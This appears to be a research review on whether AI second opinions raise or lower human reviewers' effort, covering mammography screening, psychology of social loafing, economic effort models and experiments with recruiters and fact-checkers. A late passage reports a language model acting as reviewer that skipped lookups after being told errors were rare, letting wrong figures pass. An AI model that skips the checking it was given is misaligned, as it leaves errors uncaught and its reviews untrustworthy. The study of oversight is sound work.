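# When AI second opinions raise human effort instead of lowering it

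## What an AI second opinion is and how a reviewer's effort is measured

An AI second opinion is an AI system's judgement of an item that a human is also responsible for judging. Radiologists get such opinions on X-rays, auditors on company accounts, moderators on online posts and programmers on code. The human usually makes the final decision, so the value of a second opinion depends partly on how accurate the AI is and partly on how its presence affects the human. A radiologist who knows that software will analyse the same image might look harder, to avoid missing something it catches, or might relax. So far, researchers have mostly found that effort falls or shifts from one part of the job to another. Findings that effort rises are fewer and less certain.

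Breast screening is a convenient first example because hospitals have tried AI second opinions there in several forms and on a very large scale. Many countries already have two people read every mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. This step is called arbitration.

### One mammogram, three arrangements

Take a single mammogram with a faint shadow in the left breast, hard to tell from ordinary tissue.

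In advice-first review, the radiologist sees the AI's judgement before or while forming her own. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, worked partly this way. *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity*, in The ASCO Post, reports that the software highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), the software also gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and those that scored 8 or 9 went to one, in both cases with the marks visible. Examinations with lower scores went to one radiologist without marks. A radiologist who knows these rules may take an unmarked image as a sign that the software found little.

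In blind parallel review, the radiologist and the AI judge the mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and the service then compares the two. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader with the AI. If the radiologist had passed a mammogram and the AI recommended recall, the case went to a pair of arbiters. The number of human screen readings halved, while arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283.

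That design cannot show how AI affects the first readers' effort, because they had done their work in the past, with no AI involved. In a live service they would know that software was reading alongside them, even with its verdict hidden, and that knowledge alone might change how they read.

In post-decision review, the AI checks a decision the human has already made. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this used at 12 German sites, which the software's makers call a safety net. After a radiologist reads a mammogram and calls it unsuspicious, the software shows an alert if it rates the examination highly suspicious. The alert outlines the suspicious region, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%),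 which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

A Scottish evaluation called GEMINI hid the AI's opinion for longer (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). The service released it only after both readers, and the arbiters where needed, had finished, and only where the AI recommended a recall and the humans had decided against one. Arbiters looked again at those 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. People could still overrule the software in both services, whereas some sports let a camera system overturn an official's call.

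Real products mix the arrangements. The German software also attached a "normal" tag to examinations it classified as clearly unsuspicious, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images. They were therefore doing advice-first review for these examinations, which made up 59% of the total in the AI group, and post-decision review for those that set off an alert. The overall result cannot be credited to either arrangement alone.

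### What counts as effort

Effort is the time, search and checking that a reviewer puts into an item. It differs from accuracy, since a careful reviewer can still be wrong, and from workload, which is the number of items the reviewer has to assess. Halving the screen readings, as Warren and colleagues did, reduces workload but does not show how hard anyone looks at the remaining images.

Researchers mostly record how long a reviewer spends on each item, how much of an image she looks at, which sources she opens, what comments she writes, and what share of seeded flaws (known errors placed among real items) she catches. Any of these measures can change without a change in effort.

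Time is the easiest measure of effort to collect and probably the easiest to misread. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no tag and 99 seconds on safety-net examinations. The software tags the easy images as normal, and easy images take less time with or without a tag, so the shorter time doesn't show that the tag made radiologists skim. The alert on a safety-net examination gives them something extra to read and a decision to reopen, so some of the 99 seconds goes to dealing with the AI. It would help to know how long radiologists spent on the same kinds of image without AI, but Eisemann and colleagues could not measure this for technical reasons.

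The GEMINI review times show that harder cases led reviewers to spend longer. Of the 1,345 extra reviews, 848 took no more than half a minute, and fewer than 1% of those ended in a recall. Of the 16 reviews that lasted two to five minutes, five ended in a recall. The quick reviews were still useful, since they found three of the 11 cancers, and in more than half of the cases the arbiters did not recall, earlier images showed no notable change.

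Unchanged reading time is also hard to interpret. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which readers took almost the same time without AI (146 seconds) as with it (149 seconds), and were slightly more accurate with it. The total time does not show whether they searched just as thoroughly in both conditions or, when using AI, spent part of the time on its marks and less on the rest of the breast.

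Measuring where people look should measure effort better. Cymek and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Lean back or lean in?*, asking 42 students to find defects in blurred pictures of circuit boards. The students moved a small square with the mouse to sharpen the area under it, so the computer could log how much of each board they had uncovered and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The other half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but it missed five defects in the last quarter.

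The usual measures showed no loss of effort. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, took about the same time and said afterwards that they had tried hard. Yet the students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five missed defects, against 4.2 for those working alone. The researchers suspect that these students kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered, as pilots have been known to scan a display without taking in what it shows. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample was small, five defects make a coarse scale, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give roughly 0.07. Eye-tracking cameras, used in some radiology experiments, record gaze more directly than a mouse does, but they also don't measure how much attention people pay to what they look at.

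Counts of sources and comments have the same weakness. A fact-checker can open six pages and read none of them. A programmer may write fewer comments on a colleague's code because an AI has already posted the obvious ones, which could mean she has stopped looking or that she has moved on to harder problems.

The remaining measure is how many errors a reviewer catches, but copying the AI distorts it. Suppose a reviewer would catch 70% of flaws alone and the AI catches 90%. If she repeats the AI's verdicts, her detection rate rises by 20 points while her effort drops to nothing. Scoring her on flaws the AI missed avoids this problem, which is why the five unmarked defects were the informative part of the circuit-board experiment. But cancer turns up in about six of every 1,000 screened women, so a test with enough hidden flaws to give a stable score is no longer much like the job, and people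 may search differently once they expect to find something.

A changed mix of errors can also come from a shifted decision threshold, the amount of suspicion a reader requires before she says "recall". Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements, separates the threshold from the ability to tell sick from healthy. Let H be the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls and F the share of women without cancer whom she recalls. Her ability to discriminate is

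d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A reader with H at 80% and F at 5% has a d′ of about 2.5. Now suppose she becomes more nervous about missing something and lets F rise to 10%. With d′ unchanged, H goes up to about 89%. She catches nine more cancers in every hundred, recalls twice as many healthy women, and has looked no harder at anything.

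Commercial software also lets users adjust how strict it is, and the GEMINI system came with four settings. According to de Vries and colleagues, a stricter setting than the one they used for the extra reviews would have found one fewer cancer and raised recalls by 9.3% instead of 11.3%, with the same program reading the same images. A higher d′ would be better evidence of human effort than a higher H, but it isn't conclusive, because copying a good AI also raises d′.

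Overall error rates can be a misleading measure of a reviewer's effort. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists a first opinion that came sometimes from an AI and sometimes from a colleague. Final decisions were less accurate after an AI opinion, but the AI had raised more false alarms to begin with, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the radiologists tried less. When the first opinion was wrong, the researchers estimated that the odds of the radiologist correcting it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They interpreted this as greater scrutiny. That may partly explain the difference, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot, since many were benign calcifications.

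Each of these measures has some use, especially in combination. If reviewers spent less time searching and missed more of the problems in the AI's blind spots, that would be hard to explain except as a drop in effort. If they spent more time and caught more problems independently, that would be decent evidence that effort had risen. Studies that report only one of these measures warrant more caution.

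### What company does to effort

Psychologists were studying whether people work harder alongside others long before software gave second opinions. They found that people sometimes work harder and sometimes less hard, and they gave the two effects separate names.

Social facilitation is a change in performance, often a gain on well-practised tasks, caused by the presence or scrutiny of others. The early findings looked contradictory until 1965, when the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that spectators and co-workers strengthen a person's dominant response, the one she is most likely to give anyway (Seitchik, 2016). That response is usually right on a practised task, so company helps, but it is often wrong on an unpractised one, where company hurts. *Social enhancement and impairment of performance in the cockroach*, by Zajonc and his collaborators, states explicitly that others facilitate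 the dominant response rather than performance itself.

More than 99 in 100 women screened have no cancer, so a radiologist's dominant response to a mammogram is presumably "normal". If Zajonc's rule also applied when the observer was an AI, radiologists would be expected to reach "normal" verdicts faster and more firmly rather than search for longer.

Zajonc thought other people only had to be present, not watching, to have an effect. Cottrell, Sekerak and colleagues (1968), in *Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience*, had 45 students practise nonsense words, some of them once and others up to 25 times, and then guess which word had flashed on a screen too briefly to read. Students guessed their most practised words more often when two people watched attentively than when they worked alone. The difference largely disappeared when the two people wore blindfolds.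 A common explanation is evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone is judging you.

Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social facilitation*, pooled 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants and found, to their surprise, that the effects of other people's presence had little to do with evaluation apprehension. Company made people faster on simple tasks and slower on complex ones. It also made them less accurate on complex tasks and perhaps slightly more accurate on simple ones, though unpublished null results could erase that gain. These effects were small, typically explaining between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance. However, evaluation is hard to remove from an experiment. Markus (1978) describes mere presence as what remains when the other person can't compete, reward, inform or judge, and few laboratories meet that condition. Zajonc's own evidence has also been challenged.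 According to FORRT's *Social Facilitation*, an entry in an open teaching resource on research methods, the insects in a 2020 repeat of the cockroach experiment were slower in company on both simple and complex tasks.

Social loafing means putting in less effort when sharing the result with others. Bibb Latané and colleagues made the idea famous in 1979 with experiments on clapping and shouting, in which each person made less noise in a group than alone. Such losses come partly from poor coordination and partly from lower motivation. In a 1993 review, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams tied the loss of motivation to whether anyone can identify and evaluate an individual's contribution. As Cymek and colleagues summarise the review, people loaf more when nobody can judge their share, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner performs well and when their own input duplicates someone else's.

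A reviewer working after an accurate AI meets the last two conditions almost by definition. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey found a similar effect between humans in a 2022 experiment where two people inspected the same chemical products in turn. When second inspectors saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

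Loafing is not inevitable. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, combined 622 comparisons of individual and team effort, covering about 320,000 people, and found no overall effect of teamwork. Whether effort rose or fell depended on how dispensable a person's contribution was and whether members could compare themselves with one another, and the potential for evaluation also mattered. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that psychologists came to see losses as nearly unavoidable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments. Torka and colleagues also found that people reported their effort gains but not their losses, so a reviewer's claim to be checking as carefully as ever is weak evidence.

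Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, in place of one's own checking. It concerns what a person bases a verdict on, whereas facilitation and loafing concern how hard the person works and why company changes that. A radiologist who studied every part of our mammogram, noticed the shadow and dismissed it because the software had not marked it would show automation bias without having saved any time. Another who skimmed the image because a colleague would read it too, and never looked at the AI's opinion, would be loafing without automation bias. The literature often blurs the two. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) uses "algorithmic loafing" for mindless adherence to machine recommendations, which is closer to automation bias than to what Latané measured.

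### Independence, divergence and accountability

It is partly a question for formal models why a second checker raises effort in one place and lowers it in another. The most likely practical explanations are three features of the arrangement.

A reviewer can be independent of an AI in two ways that are easily confused. Procedural independence means that the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's. A hospital can enforce this with a software setting, but no setting can guarantee error independence, which means that the reviewer is no more likely to miss a flaw when the AI has missed it too. If a radiologist and an AI each miss 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same cancer 4% of the time. If both miss the same faint tumours, the figure could be as high as 20%, even though neither saw the other's verdict.

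Among examinations that the software tagged normal in Eisemann and colleagues' data, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in about 155,000, while the control group found 25 in about 107,000. The AI group's rate was little more than half the control group's, as one would expect if the tag made radiologists less careful. But the counts are tiny, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the gap may have nothing to do with the tag.

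Visible divergence occurs when the reviewer or someone else can see that the human and the AI disagree on a particular item. The German alert shows the disagreement to the radiologist, and arbitration shows it to colleagues. In advice-first review, a disagreement may never appear, because the reviewer can adopt the AI's view before committing to her own.

Accountability is the reviewer's expectation of having to justify a judgement or bear its consequences. It can exist without any disagreement, as when a hospital audits a random sample of readings. A disagreement can also appear on a screen without consequences for anyone.

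The same features matter for scalable oversight, the search for ways for a limited number of people to supervise AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult to check unaided. Some of these methods give the human supervisor a second AI's judgement, so their value depends partly on how much checking the supervisor still does.

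## Why a second checker could lower or raise effort

A reviewer who knows that an AI will check the same item has two opposite incentives. A miss does less harm if the AI catches it, but it may also have worse consequences for her because the AI may expose it. A small model makes it possible to work out which incentive is stronger, but it is only an illustration, since its numbers are invented and real reviewers do not weigh their incentives this exactly.

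### A model of one reviewer and one AI

Suppose the reviewer spends e seconds on an item, and each second costs her c in fatigue or other work left undone. If the item has a flaw, she finds it with probability

d(e) = 1 − exp(−ke)

where k measures how quickly she finds things. The first seconds of looking achieve the most, and each extra second adds a bit less.

The AI then checks the item and catches a share, a, of all flaws. She cannot see its verdict while she works, as in blind parallel or post-decision review. L is her loss from a flaw that they both miss, and D is her loss from a flaw that she misses and the AI exposes, such as an awkward conversation or a mark on her record. Both are multiplied by the chance that an item has a flaw. For instance, if 1% of items are flawed and she loses 20,000 for each flaw that they both miss, L is 200.

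Her total expected cost is

ce + exp(−ke)[(1 − a)L + aD]

which is lowest at the point where one more second of looking saves her exactly what it costs:

k exp(−ke)[(1 − a)L + aD] = c

Without the AI, a is zero and the term in square brackets is L. With the AI, the term is a weighted average of L and D, so it is larger than L only if D is. The AI therefore makes her look harder only if exposure is worse for her than an escaped flaw.

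Here is what happens with k = 0.05, c = 1, L = 200 and an AI that catches 80% of flaws:

| Arrangement | Time per item | Flaws she misses | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46 seconds | 10% | 10% |
| AI checks afterwards, D = 0 | 14 seconds | 50% | 10% |
| AI checks afterwards, D = 100 | 36 seconds | 17% | 3.3% |
| AI checks afterwards, D = 300 | 53 seconds | 7% | 1.4% |
| D = 0, and she thinks the AI catches 90% | 0 seconds | 100% | 20% |

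When D is zero, the AI saves her 32 seconds per item, and the pair misses exactly as many flaws as she did alone. With any AI that catches less than 90% of flaws, she cuts her effort just enough to cancel out the AI's contribution, so escapes stay at 10%. At 90% she stops looking, and escapes fall only if the AI catches more than that.

In the row with D = 100, she puts in less effort than she did without the AI, but the pair lets through only a third as many flaws, so a second opinion can be well worth having even when it doesn't make anyone work harder.

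D could exceed L, even though a missed cancer is much worse than an embarrassing correction, because L measures the harm to the reviewer, not to the patient. A cancer that everyone misses may come to light two years later, and nobody may trace it back to her, whereas a colleague could see an AI's correction the same afternoon. The size of D depends on who sees the disagreement and what they do about it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) describes the same tension for tennis umpires, for whom correction is a safety net and public reversal is a reason to take care.

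The model leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a reviewer who fears being caught missing something would flag cases on weaker evidence instead of looking longer.

The last row of the table shows how sensitive the result is to her beliefs about the AI. Overrating it by ten percentage points is enough to make her stop checking, and twice as many flaws escape. If she instead underrated it, at 60%, she would spend 28 seconds per item and only 5% of flaws would escape.

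### When both miss the same flaws

The last column of the table multiplies the reviewer's miss rate by the AI's, which is right only if their errors are independent. Software engineers once assumed that programs written by separate teams to the same specification would fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which 27 such programs were given a million tests each and failed together far more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. The same seems to be true of mammograms, where lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

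Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and an AI on 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. In the example they are both wrong on 1.5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for this. If one checker misses a share p of flaws, the other a share q, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

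P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

By this formula, a correlation of only about 0.1 would double the shared errors in the clinical example. In the worked model, with effort held fixed, the same correlation would raise escapes from 10% to 12% when D is zero and from 1.4% to 2.5% when D is 300.

But the reviewer's effort wouldn't stay fixed. Suppose the fifth of flaws that the AI misses also take her twice as long to find, so k is 0.025 for them. Working alone, she would spend 49 seconds per item and miss 13% of all flaws. With the AI checking after her and D at zero, she has reason to look only for the hard flaws, and even her first second of looking is worth no more than the effort it takes. She therefore stops looking, and 20% of flaws escape, which is worse than having no AI at all. With D at 300, she would spend 55 seconds per item and 5% would escape.

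The human and the AI together can therefore do worse than the human alone, even when she knows exactly how accurate the AI is. This can happen if the AI misses some of the same errors she does and she faces no consequences when it corrects her.

### What the AI's silence implies

In advice-first review, the reviewer knows the AI's verdict before she decides how long to look. If 100 of 10,000 items are flawed, an AI that catches 80% of flaws and raises no false alarms flags 80 items. The other 9,920 include 20 flawed items, so the chance that an unflagged item is flawed drops from 1% to about 0.2%, and the benefit of looking at it falls to about a fifth of what it was. With all else as before, she would spend 14 seconds on an unflagged item instead of 46, the same as when the AI checked afterwards and she faced no penalty for exposure.

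Most real systems raise false alarms. If this one also flagged 5% of the sound items, about 14% of its flags would be right. The reviewer would spend 99 seconds on each flagged item and 15 on each of the others, for an average of 20. Her overall effort would fall by more than half, even though she would spend more than twice as long as before on the 6% of items the AI flagged. This assumes that a flag doesn't show her where to look, since that would shorten her search.

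Skimming the unflagged items is sensible for a reviewer facing these trade-offs. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly argues that people who see an AI's answer first may rationally accept it, even when their own answer would be right more often, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

Real people do miss more when an AI flags nothing, though perhaps not only for this reason. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in 300 mammograms each. A tenth of the images contained a cancer, and a computer aid flagged two-thirds of those. Overall, participants missed more of the cancers that the aid had not flagged. The gap was wider when the aid labelled every image, with messages such as "Cancer Absent" on the unflagged ones, than when it only gave alerts.

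The chance of a cancer was about 5% whether the aid showed "Cancer Absent" or no message, so a perfectly rational person would treat the two identically. The explicit message evidently influenced people beyond the information it carried. However, Patterson and Kunar had no comparison group without the aid and reported errors, not search times, so their results cannot show how much less people searched.

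Research on rare targets suggests that searching less is only part of the explanation. The quitting threshold governs how long someone searches before giving up, while the decision threshold governs how much evidence they need before answering "present". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons, found that people became much more willing to answer "absent" when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Shorter searches alone would probably have reduced that ability. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the average. Still, if an AI's silence has the same effect as rarity, some of the extra misses come from reviewers who see the target and dismiss it.

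### AI quality and decision rights

Economists have built richer models of the same problem. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who sees a machine's score for a job candidate. She can rely on the score or make the effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and making the effort subtracts C. She makes it only if, after seeing the score, she puts the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C, because outside that range she is already confident enough to decide without it.

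A more precise machine gives more extreme scores, so she checks fewer candidates. Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. With a machine that is right 65% of the time on its own, she checks 90% of candidates, and together they get 98.6% of decisions right. With a machine that is right 75% of the time, she checks only 60%, and joint accuracy falls to 96%. With one that is right 94% of the time, she checks 12%, and joint accuracy rises to about 98%. Joint accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the machine improves.

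In this model, a recruiter who underrates the machine makes better decisions because her distrust only makes her check more, and the model assumes that checking always gives the right answer. If people can be wrong after careful thought, they may overrule a machine that was right. Dell'Acqua tested the main prediction on 181 professional recruiters.

The model fits hiring better than it fits screening for rare flaws. If only 1% of items are flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer starts out below C and wouldn't check anything without a machine. An AI could then only increase her effort, by making some items suspicious enough to check. Radiologists look at every image because missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman. So the effect of AI depends heavily on how hard people would have worked without it.

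Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether it matters who has the final say. In their model, a human and an AI each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The human succeeds with probability e, which takes effort, and the AI with probability E. She gains b from her own favourite project but only a fraction β of that from the one her employer prefers, which is the one the AI recommends. If she has the final say, she works until the cost of a little more effort equals

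(1 − βE)b

and if the AI has the final say, until it equals

(1 − E)b

Both expressions shrink as the AI improves. Because β is at most 1, she never works less when she decides than when the AI does. With the paper's simple example cost function, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time and a β of 0.5, she finds the answer 60% of the time if she decides and 20% if the AI does. With no AI, she would always find it. But if β is 1, meaning she likes the AI's choices as much as her own, she finds it 20% of the time whoever decides. Radiologists and hospitals want roughly the same thing, so leaving the final decision to the radiologist may do little by itself to keep her looking.

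Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI an employer might want. A "replacement" AI is good enough to make the decisions, and an "augmentation" AI supports a human who still makes them. An "unreliable" AI has the final say but is deliberately worse than it could be, so that the human keeps trying. An "antagonistic" AI is biased towards options the human dislikes, so she works harder to avoid having to fall back on them.

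No AI in this model makes her work harder than she would with no AI. The antagonistic AI comes closest, but it raises her effort only in comparison with a more agreeable AI. At worst, its suggestion is worthless to her, and she works exactly as hard as she would without it. The model has no equivalent of D, because nothing in it penalizes her for missing something the AI finds.

The numerical examples for both models also start with a human who would be perfect alone. An imperfect AI can't improve that person's accuracy, so any loss of effort reduces it. This makes AI look worse than it would if the reviewer missed one flaw in ten when working alone.

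In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. Her effort can drop suddenly, because a tiny difference in checking skill can determine whether she checks the AI's work or accepts it unread. This can happen even if she isn't biased or mistaken about the AI. In the model at the start of this section, effort instead shrinks smoothly to zero as the AI improves.

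Paying people for accuracy can keep them checking, but it gets more expensive as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. If the AI goes from one error in ten to one in a thousand, that minimum rises a hundredfold. Better-designed pay schemes based only on accuracy slow the growth but do not stop it. They propose making the AI give wrong answers on purpose on a small share of items and paying a bonus to people who correct them. This keeps checking worthwhile however good the AI becomes, provided reviewers can't tell which items are the tests.

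### Over-trust, and a test on language models

The model closest to the one above is in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), by an independent researcher. A worker receives an AI's draft and decides how many minutes to spend checking it. The chance of finding an error follows the same exponential curve, which Lijo traces to a 1946 US Navy report on search. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to sort out if the worker misses it.

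With those figures, checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a well-informed worker lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is. She spends about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% contain an error and about 4 minutes if 2% do. A better AI therefore saves her time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work, as in the worked model when D is zero.

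If the AI makes many errors and the worker thinks it makes only a tenth as many as it does, she saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. The trouble those errors cause later turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Trusting the AI ten times too little leads to a loss of only about seven minutes.

Lijo also ran an experiment using language models, rather than people, as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs of nine figures, some of which Lijo had deliberately made wrong. It could look up each figure in the company's filings. According to the instructions, a lookup would take three minutes and an error that got through would waste ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worth it if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

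When Lijo told the model the true rate, 30%, it checked thoroughly and no wrong figures got through. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. Every error that got through came from a review in which the model never looked up a figure that would have revealed the problem.

This is good evidence that false reassurance can stop a language model from checking but, as Lijo acknowledges, weak evidence about people. The model was given explicit costs and mostly followed the arithmetic, checking either everything or nothing, whereas a tired radiologist isn't given any. In another version, the instructions told the model to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but this didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

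## Experiments on inspection, hiring, fact-checking and content moderation

In most experiments, people who are given an AI's judgement either put less effort into each item or appear to put in the same effort but catch less. The reductions in effort are often small. In one experiment, however, recruiters spent 50% longer on each job application with a mediocre AI than with none.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

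In the circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?*, students who checked boards after a robot spent as long searching as those working alone but missed more of the five defects that the robot had overlooked. Before starting, every student watched a fake inspection in which an industrial robot arm called Panda held a webcam over a tray of boards. The researchers had decided in advance which defects would carry a red mark. The students then worked behind a partition, out of sight of the robot.

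Each student spent about 90 minutes searching 320 pictures for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures contained 96 defects, spread evenly over four blocks. The 22 students who worked alone found about 80% of them. The 20 who worked with Panda have no comparable score for most of the session, because red marks already showed them all 72 defects in the first three blocks. Their own ability to find defects can be measured only on the five that Panda missed in the last block.

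Both groups sped up at about the same rate, from roughly 19 seconds per picture to 11. Afterwards, both agreed strongly that they had done a very good job and said they felt responsible for the task. A supervisor who checked the timings or asked the participants how they had done would not have noticed a problem.

The misses may have causes other than lower effort. By the last block, the students working alone had been finding defects for about an hour, while Panda's partners had mostly been looking at marks. Panda's partners had also encountered no unmarked defects in the first 240 pictures, and research on rare targets suggests that they may have noticed some of the five and dismissed them. Their scores varied much more than those of the students working alone, so a few people may have missed most of the five defects while others missed hardly any.

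On the other hand, the experiment may understate how much people loaf in a factory. The researchers point out that people in a laboratory assume someone is analysing their behaviour, which tends to discourage loafing.

### Recruiters with a good AI, a weaker AI or none

Dell’Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their normal hourly rates, which averaged about $40, and offered up to $20 more for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, based only on the candidates' likely maths ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's maths, so Dell’Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of a CV, which let Dell’Acqua count how many parts they opened.

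Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and were told the accuracy in their instructions. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The results below cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI accuracy | Time per application | Clicks | Right decisions | Agreement with the AI |
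|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 seconds | 8.1 | 72.3% | – |
| About 75% | 30.2 seconds | 8.7 | 75.4% | 53% |
| About 85% | 18.8 seconds | 8.2 | 74.4% | 74% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 seconds | 8.1 | 84.8% | 85% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent only 1.4 seconds less per application than recruiters with no AI, a difference well within the noise, although Dell'Acqua describes them as "falling asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten seconds more than those with no AI, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in time between the two imperfect AIs. This is one of the few measured cases in which people spent more time on a task with an AI second opinion than without one. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't predict the increase, because in the paper's main case a recruiter without AI already checks every candidate.

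It is unclear how the recruiters used the extra ten seconds. Reading recommendations probably doesn't explain the difference, because recruiters with the better AI had them to read too. The number of clicks hardly changed, so those with the weaker AI weren't opening noticeably more of each CV. Perhaps they spent the time deciding whether to overrule an AI they often disagreed with, which would count as effort, though of a different kind from a wider search. The extra time also fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the main task to about 8 in the second, so we don't know how much would remain after a month.

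The accuracy results are much weaker than the results on time. Recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiter's confidence. On that scale, recruiters with the 75% AI had a clearer advantage, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the statistical controls.

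Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate, because the treatment was weak and the p-value borderline. He also objects that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well", that the client was "very pleased" and that it had made "a few" mistakes. Recruiters with the weaker AI read "well", "pleased" and "some" instead. Collins suspects that people barely distinguish between 75% and 85%, and that if the difference is real, the wording caused it. In that case, a firm might keep its recruiters alert just by describing a good AI less favorably.

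The recruiters had little chance to find out for themselves how good their AI was. They practised with it on eight applications, on which the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the weaker one would make two. Hardly anyone could tell the two apart on that evidence, so the instructions probably mattered a good deal.

Collins also points out that a recruiter who copied the better AI every time would have been right in 85% of cases, but the recruiters who had it were right in only 74%. They overruled it on about a quarter of candidates, usually wrongly. However they used their attention, they would have been more accurate if they had relied on the AI more.

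The reported 53% agreement between the recruiters and the weaker AI is hard to reconcile with the other figures in the table. If the AI was right on 75% of candidates, the recruiters were right on about as many, and their mistakes were unrelated, they should have agreed on about 63%. Agreement of 53% is close to the lowest possible and would mean that the recruiters and the AI almost never made the same mistake. Either the recruiters were remarkably good at spotting the AI's errors or one of the figures doesn't describe the sample accurately.

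Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which seems fair. The extra ten seconds are several times their standard error, and they remain when Dell'Acqua controls for experience and initial accuracy. But the wording problem still applies. Recruiters took longer with an AI that was both less accurate and less warmly recommended, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of wording.

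### Fact-checking with a confident AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used a simpler task and many more people to measure how AI advice affects effort. The latest version, from August 2026, describes two rounds of an online experiment in which Americans judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could look things up, and each screen had a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their estimates.

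The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, without internet access. For each statement, the researchers extracted the probability that the model gave to "true", then adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true. When participants saw 80%, about 80% of such statements were true. This rules out one of the problems in the recruiter experiment, because participants saw an accurate probability for every statement, with no adjectives attached.

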